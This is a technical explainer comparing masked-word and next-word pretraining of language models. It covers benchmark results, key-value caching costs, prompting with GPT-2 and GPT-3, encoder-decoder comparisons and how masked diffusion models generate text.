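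The table shows how the scores of the 610-million-parameter models changed during pretraining. Each cell gives the masked-word score first and the next-word score second. The masked-word model was trained with 40% of its tokens hidden.

| Training steps | Classification | Finding names | Question answering | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 68.2 / 73.6 | 86.8 / 89.5 | 17.0 / 26.9 | 30.6 / 47.8 |
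| 5,000 | 72.5 / 78.6 | 89.4 / 91.2 | 27.9 / 34.3 | 54.5 / 65.2 |
| 10,000 | 81.4 / 80.6 | 91.3 / 92.1 | 38.3 / 38.6 | 66.3 / 71.0 |
| 20,000 | 85.6 / 82.7 | 92.0 / 92.6 | 48.4 / 40.8 | 76.2 / 75.6 |
| 40,000 | 86.4 / 83.5 | 92.0 / 92.7 | 57.9 / 42.0 | 79.3 / 76.1 |

At this masking rate, next-word prediction predicts 2.5 times as many tokens per passage as masked-word prediction. Early in training, the difference in learning speed roughly matched that ratio. After 2,000 steps, the next-word model was slightly better at classification and finding names than the masked-word model after 5,000. But the next-word model then improved more slowly, and by 20,000 steps the masked-word model was better at everything except finding names. More predictions per passage seem to speed up early learning, while practice at using the words on both sides matters more later.

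ReCoRD, a test on which the next-word model scored close to zero, inflates the average gap in question answering. On SQuAD alone, the final scores were 77.8 for the masked-word model and 69.4 for the next-word model.

The two objectives also worked well in sequence. The researchers trained for 42,000 steps, using next-word prediction for the first 10,000 and masked-word prediction for the rest. Compared with masked-word training alone, this raised scores from 87.0 to 87.9 on classification, from 92.2 to 93.1 on finding names, and from 62.8 to 67.8 on question answering, while search hardly changed. The question-answering result is less secure than the others, because an even split between the objectives scored only 59.5 on that task.

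### Where masked-word models still lead

Masked-word training remains a good choice for small models that classify or search. A search system can use an encoder to turn every document into a vector in advance, then compare those vectors with the query's. These tasks involve no writing, and they benefit from reading in both directions. BERT-base alone had 90 million downloads from the model-sharing site Hugging Face in March 2025, according to *Seq vs Seq*.

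*Seq vs Seq* trained its models on up to 2 trillion tokens. On MNLI, a masked-word model with 400 million parameters beat a next-word model with 1 billion, even after the larger model had received further training on masked words. That further training used at most 50 billion tokens, or 2.5% of the original 2 trillion. The small amount may explain why two-stage training did worse here than in *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?*, where a next-word model that had trained for 42,000 steps received 22,000 more on masked words. That model scored 88.4 on classification, compared with 87.5 for a masked-word model with equally long training.

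Next-word models adapted in this way now top the public rankings for many search and classification tasks. *Seq vs Seq* notes that these models are generally larger than encoders and have trained for longer, so the rankings do not show which objective is better at a given size.

### Why a next-word model can reuse its work

In the attention step, the network computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector for each position. Multiplying one position's query by another's key gives the attention score for that pair, and the values hold the information the network adds up. To predict the next token, a next-word model needs only the newest position's query, but it needs the keys and values of every position so far.

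Suppose the model has written "The early bird". With causal attention, the key and value at "bird" depend only on those three words in every layer, so they stay the same when the model adds "catches" and "the". A program can therefore store all the keys and values in a key-value cache and compute only one new position for each token. *Attention Is All You Need for KV Cache in Diffusion LLMs* (2025) explains that this does not affect the model's output. Causal attention, which lets next-word training score every token in one pass, therefore also saves computation when the model writes.

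A model with bidirectional attention lacks this property. Suppose it has "The early bird ___ the ___" and fills the first blank with "catches". In the first layer, only the key and value at that position change. But every other position draws on them, so all the vectors entering the second layer change, and so do all the keys and values in later layers. Unfilled blanks also affect the other positions, as *Esoteric Language Models* (2025) points out, because they are part of the input. To get an exact result, the program has to recompute the whole text after every change.

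### Counting the work for 1,000 tokens

The table shows the difference for a text of 1,000 tokens with no prompt. The third column gives the number of times the network has to process a single position through all its layers, and the last column gives the number of pairs of positions the network compares in each layer.

| Method | Steps | Positions processed | Pairs compared per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
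| Next-word, with cache | 1,000 | 1,000 | 500,500 |
| Next-word, without cache | 1,000 | 500,500 | 167,167,000 |
| Bidirectional, one blank per step | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000,000 |
| Bidirectional, ten blanks per step | 100 | 100,000 | 100,000,000 |
| Bidirectional, all blanks at once | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

To write 1,000 tokens, a next-word model that caches its earlier results processes one new position per step and compares it with itself and every position before it. That makes 1 + 2 + … + 1,000 comparisons, or about 500,000. A bidirectional model that starts with 1,000 blanks processes all 1,000 positions at each step and compares each with all of them. If it fills one blank per step, it processes 1,000 times as many positions as the next-word model and makes about 2,000 times as many comparisons. For a text of *n* tokens, the comparisons grow with *n*² for the next-word model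 and *n*³ for the bidirectional one.

Clark and colleagues estimate that one pass of BERT-base over 128 tokens takes 29 billion arithmetic operations, or about 230 million per position. At that rate, a network of this size would need about 230 billion operations to write a 1,000-token text with a cache, and about 230 trillion to fill in one blank at a time. These figures leave out the growing number of comparisons between positions in a longer text, which would widen the gap.

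The cache takes up memory. BERT-base has 12 layers and uses vectors of 768 numbers. For each token, a next-word model of the same size would store two such vectors in each layer, a key and a value. That comes to 18,432 numbers per token and about 18 million for the whole text.

### Total work and waiting time

The time it takes to write a text depends on more than the number of operations. A next-word model has to finish each token before it can start on the next, so a 1,000-token text takes 1,000 steps in a row. Each step involves little arithmetic and may leave most of a modern chip's capacity for parallel work unused. A bidirectional model does far more work per step, but the chip can process the positions in parallel.

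Suppose a step takes 10 milliseconds for one position and 40 milliseconds for 1,000. The next-word model needs 10 seconds to write a text of 1,000 positions. A bidirectional model needs 40 seconds if it fills one blank per step, but only 4 seconds if it fills ten, even though it processes 100 times as many positions as the next-word model. This shorter wait matters most when a chip serves a single user. A company with many users can have a next-word model extend many texts at the same time, which makes better use of the chip. The cost then depends more on the total work.

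Filling several blanks at once also brings back the problem of independent predictions, which can produce combinations such as "New Angeles". *Accelerating Diffusion LLMs via Adaptive Parallel Decoding* (2025) describes a method that speeds up masked diffusion models by filling several blanks per step, and reports that higher speed lowers quality.

### Reusing work in bidirectional models

An exact cache is impossible with fully bidirectional attention, but an approximate one can work well. *dKV-Cache* (2025) finds that the keys and values in masked diffusion models usually change very little from step to step, so a program can reuse old ones for a while with only a small error. *Accelerating Diffusion LLMs via Adaptive Parallel Decoding* stores a token's key and value once the model is filling blanks far enough away from it, and reports a modest speedup with very little loss of accuracy.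 *Fixed State, Long Reach* (2026) notes that most such caches are added to finished models and only approximate the full computation.

Another solution is to divide the text into blocks. *LoSA* (2026) describes how the model writes the blocks from left to right but uses bidirectional attention within each one. The keys and values of finished blocks stay fixed, so the program stores them and recomputes only the current block. If each block has 20 tokens and the model fills one blank per step, the network processes about 20,000 positions to write 1,000 tokens, instead of a million. That is still 20 times as many as a next-word model needs, and the saving depends on restoring left-to-right order between the blocks.

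## From continuing a text to carrying out a task

A next-word model can attempt many tasks without new parts, because a question, a translation or a summary can take the form of a passage to continue. BERT normally needed a new output layer and labelled examples for each task. Some later models combined masked training with a decoder and could write text. They did badly on prompted tasks straight after pretraining, but after fine-tuning on many tasks they often did better than next-word models.

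### A task as the beginning of a text

To classify film reviews with BERT, a developer adds a layer that turns BERT's vectors into two scores, one for "positive" and one for "negative". The layer's parameters start out random, so it is useless until it is trained on labelled reviews. Finding an answer in a passage takes a different layer and different labelled data. Ai, Zhan and Liu (2025), in *Foundations of GenIR*, call this need for fine-tuning a significant drawback of masked-word training and present next-word prediction as the remedy. But GPT's training method was older than BERT, and the first GPT also needed an extra layer and labelled data. The change with GPT-2 was in how researchers used the model.

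The probabilities that a next-word model already produces for the next token suit any task with a written answer. To classify a review, a program can add "This review is" to the end and compare the probabilities of "positive" and "negative". To answer a question about a document, the model can continue a text that contains the document, the question and "A:".

Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, express this in terms of probability. A system that performs many tasks needs the distribution

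p(output | input, task)

A text can begin with a description of the task and the input, and end with the output. The chain rule then gives the probability of the output, given the task and input, as a product of next-word probabilities. The user can specify the task in ordinary language without changing the network.

Ordinary web pages can teach a model such tasks because they contain examples of them. One page in GPT-2's training data gives a French patent notice, "Brevet Sans Garantie Du Gouvernement", followed by its English translation, "Patented without government warranty". A model that can translate will predict the English words better. The loss on those words is part of the total next-word loss, so a model with the lowest possible total would also have the lowest possible loss on the translation. Radford and colleagues admit that this argument is idealised. In their early experiments,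 large models did learn several tasks this way, but much more slowly than with explicit training on each task.

BERT's training would teach a model less about translation from the same page. If the program hides 15% of tokens at random, the chance that it hides every token of a ten-token translation is about 6 in a billion. Most of the translation usually stays visible, so the model can often fill the gaps from the surrounding English words and ignore the French. A next-word model has to predict the first word of the translation from the text before it, where the French is the best clue.

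### GPT-2 and tasks without examples

GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, over ten times as many as GPT. Radford and colleagues trained it on about 8 million web pages so that its training text would include demonstrations of many different tasks. They chose pages that users of the discussion site Reddit had linked to in posts with at least three points of approval.

In one experiment, GPT-2 received news articles followed by "TL;DR:", an internet abbreviation for "too long; didn't read" that often introduces a summary. The model then wrote 100 tokens, and the first three sentences served as its summary. The table shows the average of three versions of ROUGE, a measure of overlap with summaries written by people.

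| Source of the summary | ROUGE |
|---|---|
| Best system trained for the task | 32.8 |
| First three sentences of the article | 31.6 |
| GPT-2 with "TL;DR:" | 21.4 |
| Three random sentences from the article | 21.0 |
| GPT-2 without "TL;DR:" | 15.0 |

Adding "TL;DR:" raised the score by 6.4 points, so a few characters were enough to change what the model did. But the summaries were barely better than random sentences from the article. They often focused on the last part of the article or confused details, such as how many cars were in a crash.

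GPT-2 did better on CoQA, which tests answering questions in a conversation about a document. It reached an F1 score of 55 without using any of the 127,000 training examples, while people score about 89. Some of its success came from shortcuts, such as answering a "who" question with a name from the document. Radford and colleagues considered GPT-2's performance without task training "far from use-able" in practice. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) described its abilities in reading comprehension, translation and summarisation as "rudimentary".

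For translation, the researchers put pairs of English and French sentences in the prompt to help the model infer the task. GPT-2 scored 11.5 BLEU from French to English, far below the 33.5 of the best system trained without paired translations. The result still surprised the researchers, because they had tried to remove non-English pages and only about 10 megabytes of French remained in 40 gigabytes of text.

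### GPT-3 and examples in the prompt

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced it, systematically tested how much a model gains from examples in its prompt. A zero-shot prompt contains no examples, a one-shot prompt contains one, and a few-shot prompt contains several. In this kind of in-context learning, the examples affect the answer only because they are part of the text that the model continues.

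GPT-3 answered 64.3% of TriviaQA's trivia questions correctly with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several, all without documents in which to look up the answers. With several examples, it outperformed even models fine-tuned to answer from memory. On CoQA, GPT-3 scored 81.5, 84.0 and 85.0 in the same three settings, compared with 55 for GPT-2.

Most of this performance did not depend on the examples, which added about 7 points on TriviaQA and less than 4 on CoQA. They may have helped partly by showing what form an answer should take, which was why Radford and colleagues had put examples in GPT-2's prompts for a similar test. The model's size mattered more than the examples. With one example, the full GPT-3 scored 68.0% on TriviaQA, while the version that Samuel compared with DeBERTa, which had less than a hundredth of the parameters, scored 26.5%.

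A prompt can also contain worked solutions. In chain-of-thought prompting, as *Dive into Deep Learning* describes it, each example consists of a question, the intermediate reasoning and the answer. The model then writes out its own reasoning before it answers. This suits a next-word model because each step it writes becomes part of the text it uses to predict the next words. Adding the sentence "Let's think step by step" to a prompt can produce decent results even without examples.

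### Whether learning from examples needs next-word prediction

Masked encoders such as DeBERTa can also learn from examples in a prompt, and the theory by Liu and colleagues helps explain why. In this theory, a prompt is a set of solved examples followed by a new input, and the model predicts the missing answer.

In their version of masked training, the model predicts each answer from all the other examples. In their version of next-word training, it predicts each answer only from the examples before it. If a task has ten examples, the masked model always has nine to learn from, while the next-word model has between one and nine, or five on average. (The very first answer does not count, since nothing precedes it.)

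Liu and colleagues ask how much worse the trained model does than the best model of its type. For both objectives, they prove that this excess error is at most a constant times

T^(−1/s) + N^(−1/d) + k^(−1/d) + N^(−1)

Here T is the number of pretraining tasks, N is the number of examples per task, and k is the number of examples in the user's prompt. The variable s reflects how varied the tasks are, and d is the number of values in one input and its answer combined. The term with k does not contain T or N, so more pretraining cannot reduce it. If the user's tasks come from a different mix than the pretraining tasks, the limit also includes a term that grows with the distance between the two mixes.

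Two models with the same upper limit can still have very different errors, and this limit is loose. One experiment used inputs of 20 numbers and an answer of one number, so d was 21. Halving the term with k would take 2²¹, or about 2 million, times as many examples. In practice, the masked model came close to least squares, the standard statistical method for this problem, once the prompt had more than 20 examples. A GPT-2-style model did about equally well, and the two models also performed similarly when the hidden rule was a decision tree or a small neural network.

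The theory leaves out the order of the examples and the way real masked training hides random tokens, and Liu and colleagues did not test language. Their study therefore cannot show which objective lets a model learn more from ordinary text.

### Hiding words and still writing

T5, a Google model from 2019, was trained to fill gaps but could also write, because it had a decoder. Its training method, span corruption, replaces stretches of text with numbered markers, one for each stretch. If it hides "early bird" and "worm" in "The early bird catches the worm", the encoder reads "The [1] catches the [2]", and the decoder has to write "[1] early bird [2] worm", one token after another.

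T5 avoids two of BERT's problems. Its decoder receives "early" before it predicts "bird", so each prediction can depend on the earlier hidden words, as in next-word prediction. A marker can also stand for any number of tokens, so the length of the missing text is not fixed in advance. A masked objective does not by itself prevent a model from writing text. T5's training counts as masked-word prediction because the model fills gaps using the text on both sides, but the model still assigns a joint probability to the output sequence given the input.

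T5's training still differs from continuing a prompt. It usually hides about 15% of the tokens, in stretches of three on average, so the model is mostly trained to fill short gaps in existing text.

Prefix models are closer to GPT. They read the prompt in both directions and write the continuation from left to right. During training, the program splits each passage at a random point. Tokens before the split can all attend to one another, and the model learns to predict each token after the split from everything that precedes it. Only the tokens after the split, on average half the passage, count towards the loss, because the model could copy the earlier ones.

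A prefix model can still use a key-value cache while it generates text, because no position in the prompt attends to the continuation. But if the user adds a second question, the model has to reprocess the whole conversation to attend to it in both directions.

### Six combinations compared

The most direct comparison of these designs is *What Language Model Architecture and Pretraining Objective Work Best for Zero-Shot Generalization?*, by Thomas Wang, Adam Roberts and colleagues. They trained one network on next-word prediction and another on span corruption for each of three designs: a causal decoder like GPT, a prefix decoder and an encoder-decoder. In next-word prediction, the prefix decoder and the encoder-decoder predicted only the text after a random split.

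Every model processed 168 billion tokens of web text. The decoders had 4.8 billion parameters and the encoder-decoders had 11 billion. All needed roughly the same computation, because each token in an encoder-decoder passes through only one half of the network. Next-word training scored every token in the causal decoder and about half the tokens in the other two architectures, while span corruption scored about 18% of tokens.

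The researchers tested the models on two collections of tasks without giving them any examples. The EleutherAI suite contained about 30 tasks with one prompt each. The T0 suite had 11 tasks with several prompts each, and all but one of its tasks were also in the EleutherAI suite. Most tasks in both suites involved choosing between given answers.

Before fine-tuning, the causal next-word model had the best average on the EleutherAI suite, at 44.2%. The prefix decoder scored 43.5% and the encoder-decoder 39.9%, while guessing would give 32.9%. On the T0 suite, all three were within one percentage point of chance.

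Wang, Roberts and colleagues left the masked models out of this comparison because they considered those models unsuitable for prompting without further training. The evidence, given in an appendix, is that halfway through pretraining the masked models scored between 34.6% and 37.8% on the EleutherAI suite, and the others between 39.6% and 42.4%. The masked models could generate text, since each had a decoder or was one, but they had been trained only to fill marked gaps. A prompt with no gaps was probably too unlike what they had been trained on.

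The researchers then fine-tuned all six models on 13 billion tokens from many tasks, written as prompts with answers. This training included three datasets from the EleutherAI suite, but most of the suite's tests were new to the models. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Network | Pretraining | EleutherAI, halfway, no fine-tuning | EleutherAI, after fine-tuning | T0, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
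| Causal decoder | Next-word | 42.4 | 50.4 | 51.4 |
| Prefix decoder | Next-word | 42.2 | 48.9 | 54.0 |
| Encoder-decoder | Next-word | 39.6 | 44.2 | 45.8 |
| Causal decoder | Masked | 37.8 | 47.1 | 50.3 |
| Prefix decoder | Masked | 37.7 | 51.0 | 55.2 |
| Encoder-decoder | Masked | 34.6 | 51.3 | 60.6 |

The masked encoder-decoder went from last place to first. It led the causal next-word model by only 0.9 points on the EleutherAI suite but by 9.2 on the T0 suite.

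Masked pretraining helped only the models that could read the prompt in both directions. With causal attention, the masked model did worse than the next-word model on both suites. The encoder-decoder with next-word pretraining came last on both, even though it could read the prompt in both directions. The best model, the encoder-decoder with masked pretraining, had more than twice as many parameters as the decoders, so the two prefix decoders are a fairer comparison. They had the same size and attention, and the one with masked pretraining scored 2.1 points higher on one suite and 1.2 points higher on the other.

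The choice of tests affected the size of the gaps. Most of the EleutherAI prompts came from the GPT-3 paper, whose researchers had adjusted them by hand to suit GPT-3. These prompts make each task look as much as possible like continuing a text, while the T0 prompts describe the task as one would to a person. The causal model was also much stronger on the EleutherAI tasks that are not in the T0 suite, largely because of LAMBADA, where the model has to predict the last word of a passage, as it was trained to do.

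Neither suite tests long answers much. Wang, Roberts and colleagues warn that the fine-tuned encoder-decoder may not suit many open-ended writing tasks at which the causal decoder excels. Their result shows that masked pretraining can prepare a model better for following prompts, which is a different ability from writing a page of text.

### Converting one kind of model into the other

A developer who wants both abilities does not have to train two models from scratch. A causal decoder and a prefix decoder have the same parameters and differ only in which positions can attend to which others, so Wang, Roberts and colleagues could switch the attention pattern and continue training on the other objective.

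They first took a prefix decoder trained on masked prediction for 168 billion tokens and switched it to next-word prediction. It needed another 105 billion tokens to match the loss of a next-word model trained from scratch on 168 billion, so converting was 1.6 times faster. Going from next-word to masked prediction took only 51 billion tokens, 3.3 times fewer than training from scratch. These figures exclude the original model's training. When that is included, producing both models takes about 1.6 times as many tokens as producing one if masked prediction comes first, or 1.3 times if next-word prediction does.

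The second route also improved the results after fine-tuning. On the T0 suite, the converted model scored 54.9%, compared with 52.1% for a model trained on the same number of tokens with next-word prediction alone. On the EleutherAI suite, the scores were 52.3% and 51.3%, but the masked training may not explain that gain, because a next-word model that only switched to reading prompts in both directions during fine-tuning also reached 52.3%.

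An encoder-decoder was harder to convert. When the researchers used its decoder alone for next-word prediction, it learned more slowly than a new model.

### Matched pairs with more training

*Seq vs Seq* (2025) introduced the Ettin models, which allow a more recent comparison. They come in pairs of one encoder and one decoder, which have the same size, data and training schedule and differ only in objective and attention. The encoders learned by predicting single hidden tokens, as BERT did, rather than by span corruption. The researchers used Samuel's three-blank method to test the encoders on tasks meant for next-word models. They also trained each finished encoder further on next-word prediction with causal attention. The table gives average scores on ten tasks, attempted without examples.

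| Parameters | Masked-word | Masked-word, then next-word | Next-word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 million | 35.1 | 36.7 | 36.4 |
| 32 million | 36.6 | 38.1 | 38.7 |
| 68 million | 39.1 | 42.1 | 41.8 |
| 150 million | 42.9 | 43.6 | 46.2 |
| 400 million | 48.2 | 49.1 | 53.1 |
| 1 billion | 50.7 | 52.2 | 59.0 |

The advantage of next-word training grew from about 1 point in the smallest models to 8 points in the largest. Conversion worked well for models of up to 68 million parameters but closed less than a fifth of the gap at 1 billion.

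This looks less favourable to conversion than the results of Wang, Roberts and colleagues, but the amounts of training differed greatly. Their masked model received 105 billion tokens of next-word training after 168 billion of masked training, while the Ettin encoders received about 2.5% as much training on the new objective as on the old one. Wang, Roberts and colleagues also judged this conversion by the model's loss, not by its scores on tasks.

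The average combines tasks with very different results. At 1 billion parameters, the decoder answered 29.3% of TriviaQA questions correctly and the encoder 7.6%. The three-blank method may have lowered the encoder's score, but the converted model, which wrote in the ordinary way, reached only 13.1%. The encoder did slightly better than the decoder at choosing which of two words fits a sentence, with 63.2% against 62.7%.

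*Seq vs Seq* seems to be mistaken in also counting SciQ, a science quiz, among the tasks on which encoders did better, as its full results table apparently swaps two columns for the decoders. The paper's separate decoder table gives the 400-million-parameter decoder 91.8% on SciQ, well above the encoder's 65.6%.

On two harder tests, the converted 1-billion-parameter model was better than the decoder at choosing answers but worse at writing them. On MMLU, which is multiple-choice, the converted model scored 37.0% and the decoder 27.0%, close to what guessing would give. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that require written solutions, the converted model scored 18.9% and the decoder 32.0%.

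## How masked-word prediction was turned into a text generator

Much of BERT's trouble with writing came from its training recipe rather than masked-word prediction itself. Two changes to the recipe produce a text generator. Training hides a random share of each text, from none to all of it, instead of a fixed 15%, and divides the loss by that share. The loss is then an upper bound on the negative log-likelihood of whole texts, which next-word training minimises directly. Researchers call the result a masked diffusion model. It writes by filling in a row of blanks over many steps. One such model, LLaDA, did about as well as a next-word model of the same size on many standard tests.

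### Two changes to BERT's recipe

Suppose a program uses BERT to write 100 tokens, starting with 100 blanks and filling one at a time. BERT trained on passages with about 15% of the tokens hidden, but more than 15 blanks remain at each of the first 85 steps. Its training therefore prepared it only for the last 15 steps, which helps explain why its output was so repetitive when researchers gave it nothing but blanks.

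Masked diffusion gives the model practice at every stage. For each training text, the program draws a masking rate *t* between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and hides each token with probability *t*. The number of blanks in a 100-token text is then equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100. (Mask-Predict, the translation method, had already varied the number of blanks from one to all.)

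The other change is a weight of 1/*t* on the loss:

loss = average of (1/t) × Σ −log P(xᵢ | visible tokens)

The sum covers the hidden tokens, and the average covers all training texts, masking rates and choices of which tokens to hide. A 100-token text has about 10 hidden tokens when *t* is 0.1, each with a weight of 10, and about 80 when *t* is 0.8, each with a weight of 1.25. The total weight is about 100 in both cases, so texts with many hidden tokens do not dominate the loss.

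The network can stay much as it was in BERT. *Your Absorbing Discrete Diffusion Secretly Models the Conditional Distributions of Clean Data* (Ou, Nie and colleagues, 2024) proves that the right prediction for a blank depends only on the visible tokens, so the network does not need *t* as an input.

Masked diffusion takes its name from diffusion models for images, which learn to turn noise into a picture by removing a little of the noise at a time. In masked diffusion, the noise consists of blanks, called mask tokens. *Simplified and Generalized Masked Diffusion for Discrete Data* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes a process that replaces the words of a sentence with mask tokens until no words are left, and a model that learns to reverse it.

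### What the loss measures in a three-token text

The weight of 1/*t* makes the loss equal to the average next-token loss over all possible orders of prediction. The three-token text "birds sing loudly" is enough to check this. The table shows how much weight the loss gives to predictions of "sing" when different tokens are hidden.

| Hidden tokens | Probability at rate t | Divided by t | Average over all t |
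|---|---|---|---|
| Only "sing" | t(1 − t)² | (1 − t)² | 1/3 |
| "sing" and "birds" | t²(1 − t) | t(1 − t) | 1/6 |
| "sing" and "loudly" | t²(1 − t) | t(1 − t) | 1/6 |
| All three | t³ | t² | 1/3 |

The last column comes from integrating the one before it from 0 to 1. The part of the loss that concerns "sing" is therefore

−1/3 log P(sing | birds, loudly) − 1/6 log P(sing | loudly) − 1/6 log P(sing | birds) − 1/3 log P(sing)

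Suppose a model predicts the three tokens one at a time in a random order. "Sing" comes last in two of the six possible orders, so the model predicts it from both other words with probability 1/3. It comes first in another two, so the model predicts it from neither word with probability 1/3. In the remaining two orders it comes second, once after "loudly" and once after "birds", so the model predicts it from each of those words alone with probability 1/6. These are the same four weights. The same holds for "birds" and "loudly", so the whole loss equals the next-token loss summed over the text and averaged over the six orders.

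If a program hides each token with a probability of 15%, BERT's fixed rate, it hides "sing" alone 10.8% of the time and all three words 0.3% of the time. Predictions from a blank text therefore get only about 3% as much weight as predictions made with both other words visible, although writing requires the two kinds of prediction equally often.

The loss, averaged over orders, is also an upper limit on the text's negative log-likelihood. If a program picks one of the six orders at random and draws one token at a time, its probability of producing the text is the average of the text's probabilities under the six orders. Suppose three orders give the text a probability of 0.2 and the other three give it 0.05. The average is 0.125, so the negative log-likelihood is 2.08. The loss instead averages the negative logarithms, which gives (1.61 + 3.00) / 2, or 2.30. The loss is never smaller than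 the negative log-likelihood because the negative logarithm is a convex function, and the two are equal only if every order gives the text the same probability.

The loss is an upper bound on the negative log-likelihood, so lowering the loss lowers that bound. As Ou and colleagues point out, the model can still be inconsistent, since it generally gives a text different probabilities depending on the order in which its words are filled in. But the average of the distributions for the different orders is a proper joint distribution, and a program can draw texts from it.

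### Random orders before masked diffusion

Predicting in every order is an older idea than masked diffusion. XLNet's training objective, which Yang and colleagues borrowed from an earlier network called orderless NADE, maximises

average over orders z of Σ log P(x at position zₜ | x at positions z₁, …, zₜ₋₁)

If the prediction order for "birds sing loudly" is 3, 1, 2, the model first predicts "loudly" without seeing any other word, then "birds" from "loudly", then "sing" from both. The words keep their places in the sentence whatever the order of prediction.

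An ordinary next-word network cannot predict words in any order, because its input doesn't indicate which position to predict. Given only "loudly", it would produce the same probabilities for the first word as for the second. Yang and colleagues therefore designed XLNet to compute two vectors for each position, one that includes the token there and one that includes only the position and the tokens earlier in the prediction order. In masked diffusion, a blank serves the same purpose as the second vector, since it marks a position without revealing the word.

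XLNet was meant for language understanding, though. In training, it predicted only about the last sixth of the tokens in each order, so, like BERT, it was never trained to predict tokens from a nearly blank text.

XLNet's full objective has the same average as the masked diffusion loss, but each training pass works differently. In each pass, XLNet predicts tokens in one order, so every prediction has a different context. A masked diffusion model predicts all the blanks from the same visible tokens, as if each blank came next in a different order.

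Masked diffusion dates from 2021, but its first training objectives were complicated. Three teams independently found a simple version in June 2024. In *Simple and Effective Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2024), Sahoo, Gokaslan and colleagues showed that the objective is a weighted average of BERT's losses at different masking rates. Their models came within 15–25% of the perplexity of next-word models. Shi and colleagues derived the same objective and showed that one earlier version needed a separate run of the network for every token. Ou and colleagues proved that the objective matches training a model to predict tokens in random orders, a connection Hoogeboom and colleagues had noticed earlier. According to the survey *Discrete Diffusion in Large Language and Multimodal Models* (2025), the simple loss became the standard for the large models that followed.

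*Demystifying Diffusion Objectives* (2025) justifies a family of other weightings by deriving them as improved likelihood bounds. One of them weights the loss equally at every masking rate.

### Writing from a blank page

To write with a masked diffusion model, a program follows four steps:

1. Put a row of blanks after the prompt.
2. Have the model predict a token for every blank at once.
3. Keep some of these tokens and turn the others back into blanks.
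4. Go back to step 2, and repeat until no blanks are left.

With eight blanks and four rounds, the program keeps about two tokens per round. In the first round it predicts eight tokens and discards six, in the second it predicts six and discards four, and so on. The kept tokens stay in place, and the model uses them in later predictions.

If the program keeps only one token per round, it applies the chain rule in the order it fills the blanks, which removes the error from predicting tokens independently.

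Keeping several tokens per round brings the error back. Suppose the text contains "I flew to ___ ___", and the program spreads its choices randomly over *N* equal rounds. It fills both blanks in the same round with probability 1/*N*, and half of those results are cities that do not exist. The error rate is 50% with one round, 5% with ten and 0.5% with a hundred.

The error also depends on how many blanks the model fills in each round. Early on, the model has little context and many combinations of words could still fit, but later the visible tokens largely determine the rest. Shi and colleagues therefore fill few blanks at first and more towards the end. With ten rounds, their schedule fills about 1% of the text in the first round and 16% in the last. They tested it on images, which their model also produces as tokens. With 256 rounds, the schedule reduced a standard measure of error in image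 quality from 70 to 17, and they report that it also helps with text.

Because the program chooses which blanks to fill at random, some rounds fill none. The network's output depends only on the visible tokens, so the program can reuse its last result in those rounds. By Ou and colleagues' formula, writing 1,000 tokens in 1,000 rounds takes about 632 runs of the network on average.

### How many rounds are enough

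*Breaking AR's Sampling Bottleneck* (2025) proves that the error from filling blanks in parallel shrinks in proportion to 1/*N*, as it does in the example with two cities. The error is larger when the tokens depend more on each other, which the paper measures by the mutual information between each token and all the others. More rounds cannot remove the error that comes from inaccuracies in the model's own predictions.

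Whether the remaining error matters depends on the purpose of the text. If a program writes a list of 100 flights, each to New York or Los Angeles, in 50 rounds, each city name has a 1/100 chance of being wrong. On average, one name in the list is wrong, but the chance that the whole list is correct is 37%. For a list of 200 flights, 50 rounds still get 99% of the names right, but the chance of a perfect list falls to 13%. The program would need 100 rounds to bring that chance back to 37%.

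Feng, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Benefit and Limitation of Diffusion Language Model*, prove a general version of this contrast. They first show that for any language in which each token depends only on the *n* − 1 tokens before it, the number of rounds needed to get close to the best possible perplexity does not grow with the length of the text. However, the number in their proof grows quickly with *n*. If *n* is 4, halving the permitted error multiplies that number by 16.

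The paper also examines the chance that a text contains any error at all. It constructs a language with 16 symbols in which more than half of the generated texts will contain something impossible in that language unless the number of rounds grows at least in proportion to the text's length. For this language, a masked diffusion model has no speed advantage, because it needs about as many runs as a next-word model and each run processes the whole text.

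Experiments by Feng and colleagues fit the theory. On small artificial languages with texts of up to 512 tokens, a masked diffusion model needed about 64 rounds to match the perplexity of a next-word model, and it ran 1.57 times as fast. But even with 2,048 rounds, it produced some texts that were impossible in those languages, while the next-word model produced none. In English, a masked diffusion model needed only 32 rounds to write 1,024 tokens with the same perplexity as text by GPT-2-medium. Shi and colleagues warn, however, that low perplexity under another model can simply reflect less varied text, which makes this result less impressive than it sounds.

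Feng and colleagues also tested a model with 1.1 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems in which one wrong number can make the whole answer wrong. The model's accuracy fell sharply when it used fewer rounds than there were tokens.

### Which blank to fill first

The programs in Feng and colleagues' theorems choose at random which blanks to fill. A program can instead use the model's predictions to choose, which matters because some blanks are much harder to fill than others.

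A masked diffusion model, which is trained to fill in random blanks, has to learn many more prediction tasks than a next-word model. For a text of three tokens, it has to learn 12 tasks instead of three. For a text of 20 tokens, it has to learn about 10 million instead of 20. Kim, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Train for the Worst, Plan for the Best*, show that some of these tasks can be extremely hard even when the text is easy to predict in the right order.

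One of their examples amounts to a text that first gives each point in a network a random colour and then states whether various pairs of points have different colours. Predicting this text from left to right is easy, because the random colours can only be guessed and each later statement follows from two of them. But if the colours are hidden, the model has to work them out from the visible statements. With five colours and an average of about 13 to 16 visible links per point, no efficient method is expected to recover the colours, although the statements contain information about them. This result relies on an unproved prediction from statistical physics.

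Ordinary English is also easier to predict in some orders than in others. Kim and colleagues found that a masked diffusion model, though trained on all orders, predicted text best from left to right. Its average loss was 3.171 in that order, 3.245 in random order, and 3.212 in orders between the two. They also trained separate models on fixed scrambled orders. These did worse than a left-to-right model, but the gap shrank as the order came closer to the normal one. Shi and colleagues suspect that next-word models make better use of their capacity because they have only one order to learn.

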